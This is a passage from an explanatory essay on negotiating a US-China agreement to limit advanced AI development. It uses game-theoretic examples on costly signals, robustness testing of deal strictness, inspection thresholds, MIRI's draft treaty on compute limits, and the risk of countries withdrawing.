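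As the theory predicts, trustworthy pairs cooperated most often in the second round when the stakes in the first had been intermediate. But they cooperated much less than the theory predicts. Even when players knew their partner had a two-in-three chance of being trustworthy, the highest cooperation rate among trustworthy pairs was 54%. When the chance was one in three, 60–80% of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate even after intermediate stakes.

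Many players were too pessimistic. When cooperating in the first round was the better choice, players who didn't cooperate went on to guess their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who did. Yoder and Haynes think this gives some support to offensive realism, the theory that states have to assume the worst about each other, as a description of how some people behave. Leaders have advisers and more experience than students, so they might read signals better, and they also have much more to lose.

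The US-China arrangements of 2026 resemble the very small first agreement. An opportunist could accept an incident channel or an exchange of testing methods without giving up any AI development, so China's cooperation on these is weak evidence that it would keep to a cap. A six-month limit on the largest training runs, with inspectors on site, would be a better test, though either government might find it too risky.

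A signal is evidence only about the people who chose to send it. If Trump gave up something he valued in a concession, Beijing would learn something about Trump but little about his successor. An American company's decision to withhold a model at its own expense wouldn't show what the president wants.

### Finding a deal that works for several motives

A negotiator may not need to know the decision-makers' actual motives. Robustness testing means trying a proposed deal against many plausible sets of motives and keeping the parts that work under most of them. Suppose Beijing has one of four motives, and each would lead it to accept a different range of strictness.

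| Beijing's main motive | Least strict | Most strict |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 10 | 50 |
| Party control | 20 | 60 |
| Superintelligence, and it expects to lose the race | 30 | 70 |
| Superintelligence, and it expects to win the race | 0 | 15 |

Suppose also that the president would sign any deal, and that the strictest deal the pivotal senator would accept is either 35 or 45. That makes eight combinations. A deal at 30 works in six of them and fails only if Beijing expects to win the race. A deal at 12 works in four, and a deal at 40 works in three.

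The negotiators can now narrow their question to whether Xi thinks China is winning. They don't need to know whether he cares more about growth or control, because a deal at 30 suits him either way.

Some combinations are more likely than others, so a deal that works in six of eight doesn't necessarily have a 75% chance of success. If there were a 60% chance that Beijing expected to win, a deal at 12 would be more likely to succeed than one at 30.

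The same approach can help decide how strong inspections should be. An opportunist who gets 2 from mutual restraint, 1 if caught cheating and 3 from cheating undetected will comply if inspectors have at least a 50% chance of catching a breach. The required chance rises to 67% if undetected cheating is worth 4, and to 80% if it is worth 6. Inspections with an 80% chance of catching a breach would deter all three types of opportunist, so negotiators would not need to know which one governs China.

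Bueno de Mesquita similarly runs his model many times with slightly different versions of his experts' estimates, and reports a range around the forecast. In the earlier example, any position between 20 and 60 for the Chinese leader gives a forecast between 25.5 and 43.6. If the other numbers were right, a modeller could therefore be fairly confident that China would support some limit, but not that it would support one as strict as 40.

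A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, is partly designed to appeal to governments with different motives. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The halt is mainly meant to stop AI from escaping human control. But Scher and colleagues point out that it would also reduce the risks of mass unemployment, misuse and instability between countries, so a government could support the treaty even if it wasn't worried about losing control of AI.

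The drafters' argument covers several reasons to want a halt, but a government that expects to win the race may still refuse. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

Robustness testing has two other weaknesses. First, analysts can only test the motives they think of. Before the 2003 invasion, an American list of Saddam Hussein's possible reasons for obstructing inspectors might well have left out his wish to keep Iran unsure whether he had banned weapons. Second, the deals that suit the most motives may do the least. An incident channel would probably pass nearly every test, but it wouldn't slow AI development.

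### What inspectors can't prevent

Scher and colleagues rely heavily on verification because they expect the parties to distrust each other. Their treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². Groups of more than 16 advanced chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept in monitored buildings. Inspectors would check how the chips were used, and governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers.

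These measures could expose secret cheating but, as the drafters say, they do not prevent a country from breaking the agreement openly. To prevent this, the coalition would rely on export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, disrupting the country's AI projects. Such threats might deter a small country but are less convincing against the United States or China, because the two lead the coalition and each would be hard for the other to punish.

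A country might openly leave an agreement because its leader has changed. In the earlier example about sharing control of AI, an equal share is worth 50. An American president who puts the loss from a catastrophe at 100 prefers sharing to racing and stays. A successor who puts the loss at 50 values racing at 54 and leaves. Inspectors may have reported full compliance until the day the country announced its withdrawal.

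A shift in power can have the same effect without a new leader. In that example, a Chinese leader who puts the loss at 50 and has a 20% chance of winning values racing at only 6. If better domestic chips raised China's chance of winning to 80%, racing would be worth 54 to him, and he would want to leave too, even if he had been sincere when he signed.

This also limits what a costly signal can show. A weak country may hold back because it has little chance of winning, so its restraint doesn't reveal what it would do if it became stronger. Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that shifting power makes signals harder to believe, but they cite later models in which states can still reassure each other.

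The risk grows with the duration of the agreement. If each new leader in either country had a 15% chance of preferring to race, an agreement would have a 44% chance of surviving five changes of leader.

Verification still makes it less dangerous to let countries leave a treaty. If inspectors know where the chips are, the other side can see what a country that wants to race is starting with, and can respond at once. A required notice period would help for the same reason, although a six-month notice requirement didn't stop Bush and Trump from leaving their arms control treaties.

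A country will stay in the agreement only if it remains worth more to that country than racing. In the example, a 60% share of control would be worth 60 to the American successor or the stronger China, so either would stay. The other country would get 40, which is still better than racing with a 20% chance of winning, but its leaders might have to persuade people at home to accept less than they were first promised.
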